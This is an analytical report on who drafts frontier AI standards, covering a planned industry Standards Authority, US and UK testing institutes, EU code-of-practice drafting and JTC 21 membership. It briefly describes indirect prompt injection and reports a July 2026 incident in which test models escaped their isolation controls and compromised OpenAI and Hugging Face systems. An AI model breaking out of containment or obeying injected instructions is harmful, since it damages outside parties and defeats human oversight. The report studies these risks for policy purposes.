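In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. As far as public reports show, it was still a plan at the start of December.

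李 (2026) relays what The Information's sources said about the Authority's tasks in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not agreed whether the Authority should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

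The Authority would also set the benchmarks that decide which models it covers. The planners did not expect the first assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, though these developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. 信報財經新聞's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* (2026) adds that the standards would be voluntary. The companies had not settled who could become a member. This matters to a small developer because its models might come under the standards years after other companies had written them.

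The working group was also considering candidates for senior posts, including some it had not yet approached. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people know how to test frontier models, and the same experts may end up advising the companies, the government and the new body.

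*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. They have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. US law also requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, while an AI company could decline to follow a voluntary standard. FINRA reserves board seats for small firms, and the AI companies have not yet decided whether to do the same.

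According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical for a different reason. They thought companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation in response to public worry, and that this may not solve the underlying problem.

### Google's alternative and the White House accord

Google has also proposed the Federal AI Regulation Organization, which industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify their own compliance to the organization before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. The government would not get a general power to block releases. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's proposal with those of four other companies.

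Established audit firms would inspect each developer once a year, at first checking whether it had followed its own stated process. The audit could catch a skipped test only if the developer had promised to run it, so a hospital that wanted tests on hospital records would still need to influence the developer's own framework.

Google's partners in the Standards Authority, OpenAI and Anthropic, want different things from the government. OpenAI wants the government to strengthen CAISI as the central testing body but does not address whether CAISI should be able to stop a release. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block models posing a significant risk of catastrophe. The three companies may therefore agree on testing methods long before they agree on what should happen when a model fails a test.

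The White House has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies met President Trump and signed what Austin calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a "morally binding" promise to regulate themselves. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) discusses a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies, which appears to be the same document. Londono considers it in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Participation was by invitation, so small developers and deployers could not ask to join, as they can at INCITS.

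### What the government institutes do

CAISI is part of NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. It tests frontier developers' models before release and also evaluates foreign models, according to NIST (2026). The testing agreements give frontier developers regular contact with the government's testers, while downstream developers and deployers can get involved in other ways.

Deployers and small developers can answer CAISI's public requests for information, which takes staff time but no membership. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises replies to a request about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The respondents included Amazon, the Frontier Model Forum, the search company Perplexity, and the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike. They broadly agreed that the main threat was indirect prompt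 injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and that defences inside the model were not enough. Companies that build products therefore raised a risk that arises in use, and the frontier developers' association agreed with them. The replies show that these companies took part, but not that CAISI changed anything as a result.

NIST also runs a consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that NIST renamed it and opened it to new members in May 2026. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* describes the earlier version as a meeting place for AI creators and users, researchers and civil society groups. One of the new consortium's six task groups works on a "zero draft" about testing AI, a text that NIST prepares with outside input and then offers to a standards body as a starting point. Since the content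 of first drafts tends to survive, a small firm might influence a standard more here than by commenting on the finished text at INCITS.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and publishes research on the results. It also works with academics and the security services. It has no legal power to stop a model's release. Anyone can use or suggest changes to Inspect, its open-source testing software. Small developers therefore have some chance to improve the tools that others test with, but contributing doesn't give them a vote on what counts as a pass.

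The table compares formal access to each body. For the two bodies that do not yet exist, it describes the plans.

| Body | Who may enter | Who drafts | Who decides | Cost of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers with general-purpose models near the frontier | Staff and member firms, with outside experts | Board of member firms | Membership fees |
| INCITS frontier project | Any affected organisation or individual | Committee members | Committee votes, then Executive Board approves | A fee, plus staff time |
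| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | Working group set up by three companies | Undecided | Undecided |
| Federal AI Regulation Organization | Developers would certify to it; other seats unclear | Unclear; audits would start from developers' own processes | Government would supervise | Industry would fund it |
| White House accord | Companies that the White House invited | Signatories would set standards together | Signatories, voluntarily | No published fee |
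| CAISI and the NIST consortium | Anyone may answer requests; organisations may apply to the consortium | NIST, with outside input | NIST, for its own documents | Mainly staff time |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers and experts, by agreement | Institute staff | The Institute, for its own tests | Mainly staff time |

### The cartel objection

On 13 September 2026 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, published an essay against letting a few dominant companies write the rules. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but argues that "the dispute is over who writes them", who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect. He calls the leading companies a cartel that uses fear to win an exception from competition law.

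Gomez has a commercial reason to object. Cohere sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and it competes with the companies he criticises. A standard that its rivals wrote could raise its costs or make its products look less safe. This interest also gives him a reason to notice problems the three companies might overlook.

His first precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC recognised three rating agencies for its capital rules but published no criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The comparison fits the Standards Authority imperfectly, because no regulator has given the Authority official status. It would fit much better if a law, a large customer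 or an insurer began to require the Authority's certificate before it had published fair terms for entry.

The second precedent is closer to downstream developers' situation. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition rules after arguing that modern cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers needed to control who sold and serviced them. A frontier developer could make a similar case for deciding who may fine-tune its models. Some control might be sensible for safety, but it would also let the developer choose its competitors in fine-tuning.

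The word "cartel" fits an agreement to slow down development better than an agreement on how to test for biological risks. Companies that share a testing method still compete on price, quality and release dates. A slowdown agreement would restrict what they sell, as cartels do, even if its purpose were safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the day before Gomez's essay appeared, and Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him, according to The Straits Times.

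Developers respond first by pointing to their expertise. Hassabis argues that the testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire first-rate staff and pay for computing power. Few other organisations could supply either. This is a good reason for frontier developers to fund the tests and help design them, but a weaker one for letting them control membership, since a hospital can judge whether a test report is useful without knowing how to train a model.

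The duties would also fall mainly on the companies drafting the standards, at least at first. Small developers might be glad to stay outside the Authority's scope. But frontier companies' policies have affected other firms before, through laws and contracts.

According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and adds that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would go further. If these accounts are right, the companies did not push the government out, and two of the plan's most effective opponents led companies far larger than Cohere.

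Competition law remains an obstacle, and the companies have called it the biggest barrier to cooperation on safety, according to Austin. The White House accord approves regular meetings at which they would "establish standards and best practices", which Austin reads as a soft antitrust waiver. That waiver is fragile. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. A voluntary accord also cannot amend antitrust statutes, which states and private companies can enforce in court. Private rivals brought both the plastic conduit and the boiler cases.

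Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, a standards body that notifies the authorities of its work can limit its antitrust liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, it must use procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act does not protect the companies that take part. A Standards Authority that only its three founders could join would be unlikely to qualify, so the founders have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to let other companies in.

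## What happened when Europe invited smaller parties to take part

The European Union has twice invited small companies, charities and academics to help write detailed AI rules. The first process ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and produced the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The second, in a committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is still producing harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. Smaller parties joined both, but it is much harder to tell what they changed.

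### Drafting the code of practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to the code. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organised the drafting and appointed independent chairs, many of them academics, to lead four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. About 1,000 people and organisations signed up. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline.

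Unlike members of an INCITS committee, participants could not vote. They could only try to persuade the chairs, who wrote the text, or the Commission and the member states, which had to approve it. Access to the chairs therefore mattered more than the number of participants on each side.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated that access with the German organisation LobbyControl. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, relies on interviews with insiders and on leaked lobby papers. It found that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations but invited only model providers to separate workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list, so the list probably had a little over 30 names.

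The other 350 or so organisations attended working-group meetings and crowded plenary sessions. They submitted questions beforehand on an online platform. Other participants could vote for the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During a meeting, attendees could not post comments or unmute themselves. A representative of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said attendees could respond to speakers only with emojis. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes fell before the AI Office had shared the document under discussion.

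Ranking questions by votes favours problems that many participants share. A hospital with a narrow but serious concern would have needed allies, who were hard to find. The head of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

The AI Office sorted organisations by what they did rather than by size. Mistral and the Finnish developer Silo AI, both far smaller than Google, were on the workshop list. A company that only built on someone else's model did not qualify, even if it was a large bank. This gave small developers a possible way to take part that downstream developers and deployers lacked.

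Some model providers thought the process favoured their critics. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". By one count, model providers were about 4% of participants. The workshop list suggests they were about 8% of approved organisations, a figure that excludes individuals.

Google was right about the numbers, but the campaigners were right that developers had better access to the chairs. A developer could explain an objection to the chairs directly, without the organisations that disagreed with it in the room. According to the campaigners' sources, the AI Office promised to circulate minutes of the workshops but did not.

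The AI Office had a reasonable case for meeting providers separately, since they know which tests are feasible and the code would govern their conduct. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. But the office could also have held similar workshops for downstream developers or civil society while the text was still open. It held one for civil society only after the third draft. According to the Article 19 representative, officials said at that point that only minor changes were possible.

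Sources told the campaigners that outside consultants also reviewed or summarised some of the written comments for the drafters. One of the consulting firms, Wavestone, had won a partnership award from Microsoft in 2024. The campaigners found no distorted summaries, but a small company that relied on written comments could not have checked how the consultants presented its argument.

Model providers could also refuse to sign the code, which would have achieved little without signatures. No change to the meetings could have removed this advantage. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Google eventually signed, but Meta refused. Downstream developers could not make the same threat because they had nothing to sign.

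### Three requests and the final text

Downstream developers wanted better documentation of the models they build on, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's earlier complaint about training data showed. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, already required model providers to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. The code's first draft included a measure on this, the third draft introduced a single documentation form, and the final text kept the form. Signatories must also publish a contact for requests and normally supply the information within 14 days.

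The 14-day limit is a practical gain, because the Act sets no deadline for answering such requests. But a small firm still gets only a description of the training data. It is impossible to say who secured the form or the deadline, because large customers would have wanted both and a standard form makes the AI Office's work easier.

Small developers wanted lighter duties. The final version of the code's safety and security chapter allows simplified compliance, such as exemptions from some reporting commitments, for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are too large for the usual definition of a small business. Under the Act, however, reporting commitments were already supposed to reflect differences in size and capacity. The Commission had also proposed special treatment for small mid-caps across many EU laws in May 2025, so their inclusion probably owed more to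 general policy than to comments on the code.

The benefit is small in any case, because the safety chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk, and few small companies can afford to train one.

Many small firms cared more about a third question, which was whether fine-tuning a model would make them its provider, with all the resulting duties. The Commission answered it outside the code, in guidelines of July 2025. As a rough test, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost all ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The answer favoured downstream developers, but large model providers also benefit when customers can adapt their models without taking on new legal duties.

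The result suited smaller companies in all three cases, but there is no good evidence that their participation caused it in any of them. No public table matches each comment to an edit. The first two requests had a basis in the Act before drafting began, and larger companies clearly supported the third.

The evidence is better for a change that large companies wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination should move from the code's mandatory list of risks to its optional one. The third draft made that change. It also weakened a duty to carry out copyright checks on datasets obtained from others, requiring only "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". Both companies had opposed the original duty.

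The papers show what the two companies asked for, and the drafts show that they got it, but the requests may not have caused the changes. The chairs may have agreed with a legal argument, for example that the Act's definition of systemic risk did not cover this kind of discrimination. The US government was also pressing the Commission over the code. Even so, the campaigners could match specific requests to specific edits, and nobody has published a comparable match for a small software firm.

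Civil society groups also objected to the third draft because they thought it made downstream developers solely responsible for assessing some risks. Small software firms had reason to object too.

### JTC 21 and its members

The other process takes place in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Its standards cover matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, for example software that ranks job applicants, whoever trained the underlying model. They are not frontier standards, and the AI Act leaves general-purpose models to the code. But there is more evidence about who took part in JTC 21 than there is for any frontier standard. It comes from a campaigners' count, a survey of members, an Ombudsman's inquiry and two sets of written answers from the Commission.

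Experts draft the text in five working groups, where they speak for themselves or their employers. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, then vote on it. Small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions each have a European organisation that has a legal right to take part and gets EU money to help pay for it, but cannot vote.

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* assembled one in January 2025, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It found 143:

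| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but those firms usually had one representative each, while Microsoft and IBM each had four.

The campaigners acknowledge that their list is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total was exactly 200, the list left out 57 people. Assuming the campaigners classified everyone on it correctly, companies and consultancies would make up 39% of the committee if none of the 57 came from them, and 68% if all did. The campaigners' figure of 55% is therefore plausible but uncertain.

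The Commission accepted in the same reply that industry was still the majority. But a year later, in its answer to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent the questionnaire to members in March 2025.

The committee's membership may have changed between the two counts. People who care about diversity may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the categories. Even the Commission cannot settle the question from the membership list, which gives the national body that appointed each expert but not their employer.

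The total also matters less than who does the work. A participant in one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. This is a single anonymous estimate, but Ingvarson also found a small active core in an ISO task group.

### How companies multiply their voices

A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. Each body sends experts to JTC 21, so a multinational's employees can represent several countries there. One long-serving expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had seen people from seven countries make very similar points, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European Consumer Organisation, also described experts from different countries defending comments by colleagues at the same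 company.

A small firm can usually take part through only one country, with one expert, if it can spare one. Judging by the few published membership lists, national committees are not much more balanced. Industry held 30 of the 52 places on the Dutch AI committee, and two of the 89 members of the British one came from civil society. People working for Microsoft regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader has to present the national committee's agreed position but can choose how forcefully to do so.

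Newcomers also face delays. An expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to the committee's documents, while some colleagues had worked on standards for twenty years. Trade unions, consumer groups and others set up the task group on inclusiveness partly to reduce such problems. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) jointly suggested the group, which began in January 2023. It meets monthly and publishes a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman.

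For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 leading European organisations that develop AI applications, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing, about how firms, especially start-ups and small businesses, were dealing with the same planned standards. Time was among the main problems, because the standards would arrive shortly before firms had to comply. The interviews provide useful evidence on costs and preparation but cannot show whether smaller firms changed a standard. Mistral and Helsing can also hire compliance staff much more easily than a typical start-up, so the sample probably understates the difficulty.

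### Where the text moved

The best-documented argument within JTC 21 was about ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for 42001 to serve as the European standard. Many of these companies had already contributed to it. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also editing JTC 21's work on the subject.

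Adopting the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 would have saved work for companies that sell worldwide. But the standard covers an organisation's processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. Unlike the Act, it also includes risk to the organisation in its definition of risk, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits.

JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted European law and replacing the rest. The argument delayed the work by more than a year. The Commission then ruled 42001 unsuitable for meeting the Act's requirement, and JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reports that the committee also declined to develop two other key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

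Large companies sent more people and still lost an argument about the text. Smaller participants may deserve some of the credit. Civil society experts told the campaigners they were making a positive difference in the working groups, though that is their own account. The Commission probably mattered more, since it decides whether to cite the finished standard. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 a dozen reviewed every draft. That gives a consumer group a powerful ally in those meetings if it can show that a clause conflicts with the Act, but it doesn't help a small firm that wants a cheaper test the law neither requires nor forbids.

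Small businesses have one formal advantage in the committee. Small Business Standards is the convenor, in effect the chair, of the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The working drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether small firms got easier requirements as a result.

### The decision of October 2025

The standards were badly late. The Council of the EU gives their original deadline as April 2025, which the Commission moved to August 2026. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise committees such as JTC 21, agreed to exceptional measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes.

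First, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group from experts who were already active. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". Normally the working groups would have finished the drafts themselves.

The second change applies after the public enquiry, in which national bodies and other interested parties comment on a draft. CEN and CENELEC normally address the comments and then hold a formal vote of their national members. Under the package, they can publish a standard without that vote if the enquiry has a positive result. JTC 21 would then address the comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) adds that the boards paused new work.

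CEN and CENELEC argued that companies urgently needed the standards, which the two bodies hoped to have ready by the last quarter of 2026. They said that they had consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and that the measures were temporary. Small companies had reason to welcome speed, because without a harmonised standard a firm has to work out for itself what the Act requires, and a large company can more easily pay lawyers to do that.

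But the package also removed some of the few opportunities that part-time participants had. "Already active" experts are mostly those whose employers can spare them, although consumer representatives also follow every working group. A small software firm that had saved its effort for the working-group stage would find the text nearly finished. The public enquiry, normally a firm's last chance to affect the technical content, would also help it less, because under the shortcut even a good comment could come too late for the version that first gives companies legal protection. By the time JTC 21 revised that version, companies would have built their procedures around it.

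The case for hurrying also weakened soon afterwards. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports a November proposal to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Legislators instead chose the fixed postponement to December 2027. This gave JTC 21 more than a year beyond the date it had been rushing to meet, although firms would need some of that time to apply the finished standards.

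The first result suggests that CEN and CENELEC did not always use the shortcut. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the enquiry on the quality management standard ran for twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment alongside the national bodies. iTeh Standards' catalogue lists a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the national members apparently had a final vote on this standard.

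Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

The other standards have taken longer. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg's government, still listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as under development. The risk management standard had seemed close to public enquiry the previous November, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. A small drafting group can shorten arguments about wording, but a draft still has to go through enquiry and the Commission's review.

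### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants disclose their clients, make the committee's minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

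The European Commission replied in February 2026 that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that it did not hold information about the experts' employers. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that this public interest did not extend to drafts, minutes or lists of members, since a standard has no legal effect before the Commission cites it. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards.

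The campaigners had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good reason not to ban people with an interest, but a poor reason to keep their employers' names private, because a company can contribute its expertise just as well when it is named. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

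Anjinho was not fully satisfied. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

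The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), credits the Commission with taking concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewing their work in a meaningful way, and trying to involve more of civil society. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

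Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, none of which are binding. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) carried that request in its headline two days later. Unless CEN and CENELEC change their rules, a small company that wants to see the minutes will have to register with its national standards body and ask to take part, as the Commission advised in January 2025.

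## Whether developer-written standards neglect risks that arise in use

Who drafts frontier standards would matter less if the standards covered everyone's risks, but critics of the frontier developers think they do not. A testable version of their claim has two parts, either of which could be wrong: that standards written mainly by frontier developers cover pre-release testing for severe misuse well, and that they poorly cover the risks of adapting a model, connecting it to other systems and using it.

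### Risks that appear after release

A deployment-stage risk arises from how people adapt, connect, sell or use a model after its release. One example is a nurse's growing trust in a model's summaries, which nobody can observe until a hospital has the tool. A model's knowledge of how to grow a dangerous virus is not a deployment-stage risk, because the developer can test for it before any customer has access. Criminal use is partly a deployment-stage risk, because the model's ability to help criminals exists at release, but how many will use it, and for what, becomes clear only later.

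*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a study of what AI companies publish, mentions several cases. The Snapchat case below comes from *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), a review of developers' policies by the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

| Source of the risk | Documented case |
|---|---|
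| Adaptation weakens a model's safeguards | Fine-tuning on harmless data eroded safety training in the experiment that Williams and colleagues cite |
| Sale through another company hides failures from the developer | Users of Snapchat's My AI, which ran on an OpenAI model, reported bad answers to Snapchat and not to OpenAI |
| People rely on false answers | Invented material in legal work created liability risks |
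| Users become emotionally dependent | Lawsuits accuse Character.ai of making addictive chatbots that encouraged self-harm among teenagers |
| A company loosens the limits on a released product | OpenAI dropped restrictions on imitating real people with its image generator |
| Criminals and propagandists use a released model | Anthropic reported in 2025 that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks |

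The first case is an experiment, and the lawsuits contain allegations, so the table illustrates the risks without showing how common they are.

One serious incident from July 2026 doesn't fit the definition. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Because the tests harmed an outside company, attention to the period before release addresses real harm.

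### Three texts sorted by stage

If developer-written standards neglect risks that arise in use, the neglect should be visible in the documents, and three are useful here because different people wrote them. Independent chairs drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that deals with severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one developer's policy. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the safeguards that the Forum's members use or are researching.

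The table lists a part of a document under "before release" if the main work it requires must be finished by the time customers get the model, or if it describes a safeguard built in during training. A part goes under "after release" if it mainly applies once people are using the model. Parts that apply about equally at both times go in the middle column.

| Text | Before release | Throughout | After release |
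|---|---|---|---|
| EU chapter, ten commitments | 4: identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, reporting on the model | 5: adopting a framework, safety safeguards, security, assigning responsibility, documentation | 1: reporting serious incidents |
| OpenAI's framework, six parts on assessing and reducing risk | 4: identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, setting risk tiers | 1: safety safeguards | 1: responding to incidents |
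| Frontier Model Forum's report, five kinds of safeguard plus their testing | 2: limiting dangerous knowledge, training models to refuse | 1: testing whether safeguards work | 3: detecting misuse, controlling access, helping outside defenders |

All ten commitments in the EU chapter include at least one duty that continues or begins after release. For example, signatories must reassess their framework at least every twelve months once a model is on the market, and they may have to withdraw or recall a model whose risks become unacceptable. One count puts four commitments before release and only one after, but that result depends heavily on how they are sorted.

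Four measures in the chapter are especially hard to place.

Measure 3.5 contains the chapter's main duty to monitor a model after release, although it is part of the commitment on analysing risks, which mostly happens before release. It lists eleven methods, including collecting users' feedback and talking regularly with the people affected. Signatories must consider these methods but need not use all of them. They must monitor the model inside their own products, but they have no equally firm duty to monitor it inside another company's product, such as the hospital tool in the earlier example. Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the released model, but the evaluators would be testing that model, not the hospital's version of it.

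Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be robust enough against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's limits) and fine-tuning attacks. The developer builds these safeguards before release, but they operate while the model is in use.

Measure 7.6 requires a new report when something has materially undermined the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. One example is a material change in how people use the model or integrate it into other systems. The model's sudden spread through hospitals might qualify, but only if it affected one of the severe risks the chapter covers.

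Measure 10.1 calls for a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information", so a developer that never asks its customers how they use the model would have little to describe.

Moving risk analysis and model reports to the middle column, which would be defensible, leaves two commitments before release, seven throughout and one after.

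The Frontier Model Forum's report describes more safeguards that operate after release than before it, although by the critics' account this association of frontier developers should care least about that period. According to the report, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but a model may infer the missing knowledge from what remains, and a user can supply it in a prompt. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something may also be easy to reverse. The Forum reports that developers therefore currently rely more on safeguards after deployment, which they can put in place and assess more reliably.

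OpenAI's more recent account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also addresses use, covering research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident response in turn. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors its models across most internal and external uses. OpenAI is describing its own practice, which it could change more easily than a legal duty.

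These documents also apply after release. Their more serious gap is in the kinds of harm they cover.

### Which harms count

The Frontier Model Forum limits its report to weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems acting or improving themselves autonomously. A filter for bioweapons questions works after release, but it will not detect that a summarising tool has left out a patient's allergy. The report mentions downstream developers only briefly, as companies that might find some of the same filters and monitoring useful.

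OpenAI's framework covers four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. If a flaw in the summarising tool contributed to one death in each of 60 hospitals over a year, the total would exceed 50, but no single incident would come close. OpenAI could still treat this case as severe, because the definition gives the figures only as an example, but none of the four categories obviously covers it.

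The EU chapter is somewhat broader. Signatories must always assess four risks, which closely match OpenAI's categories, and must also look for others. The examples they must consider include risks to public mental health, privacy and non-discrimination. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. A much weaker model could also leave an allergy out of a summary, so a developer could reasonably argue that this risk is not systemic.

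Incident reporting covers more kinds of harm than risk assessment, so a developer might have to report a death from a kind of failure it had never been required to test for. If a signatory's model directly or indirectly led to someone's death, the signatory must send a first report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is fifteen days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health. Reasonable suspicion of a link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report.

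That would be useful to regulators, but the developer first has to learn of the incident. Signatories must check sources such as media reports and incident databases, and tell downstream companies and users about any direct reporting channels. If neither the hospital nor its software supplier connects the death to the model, the ten-day period does not start.

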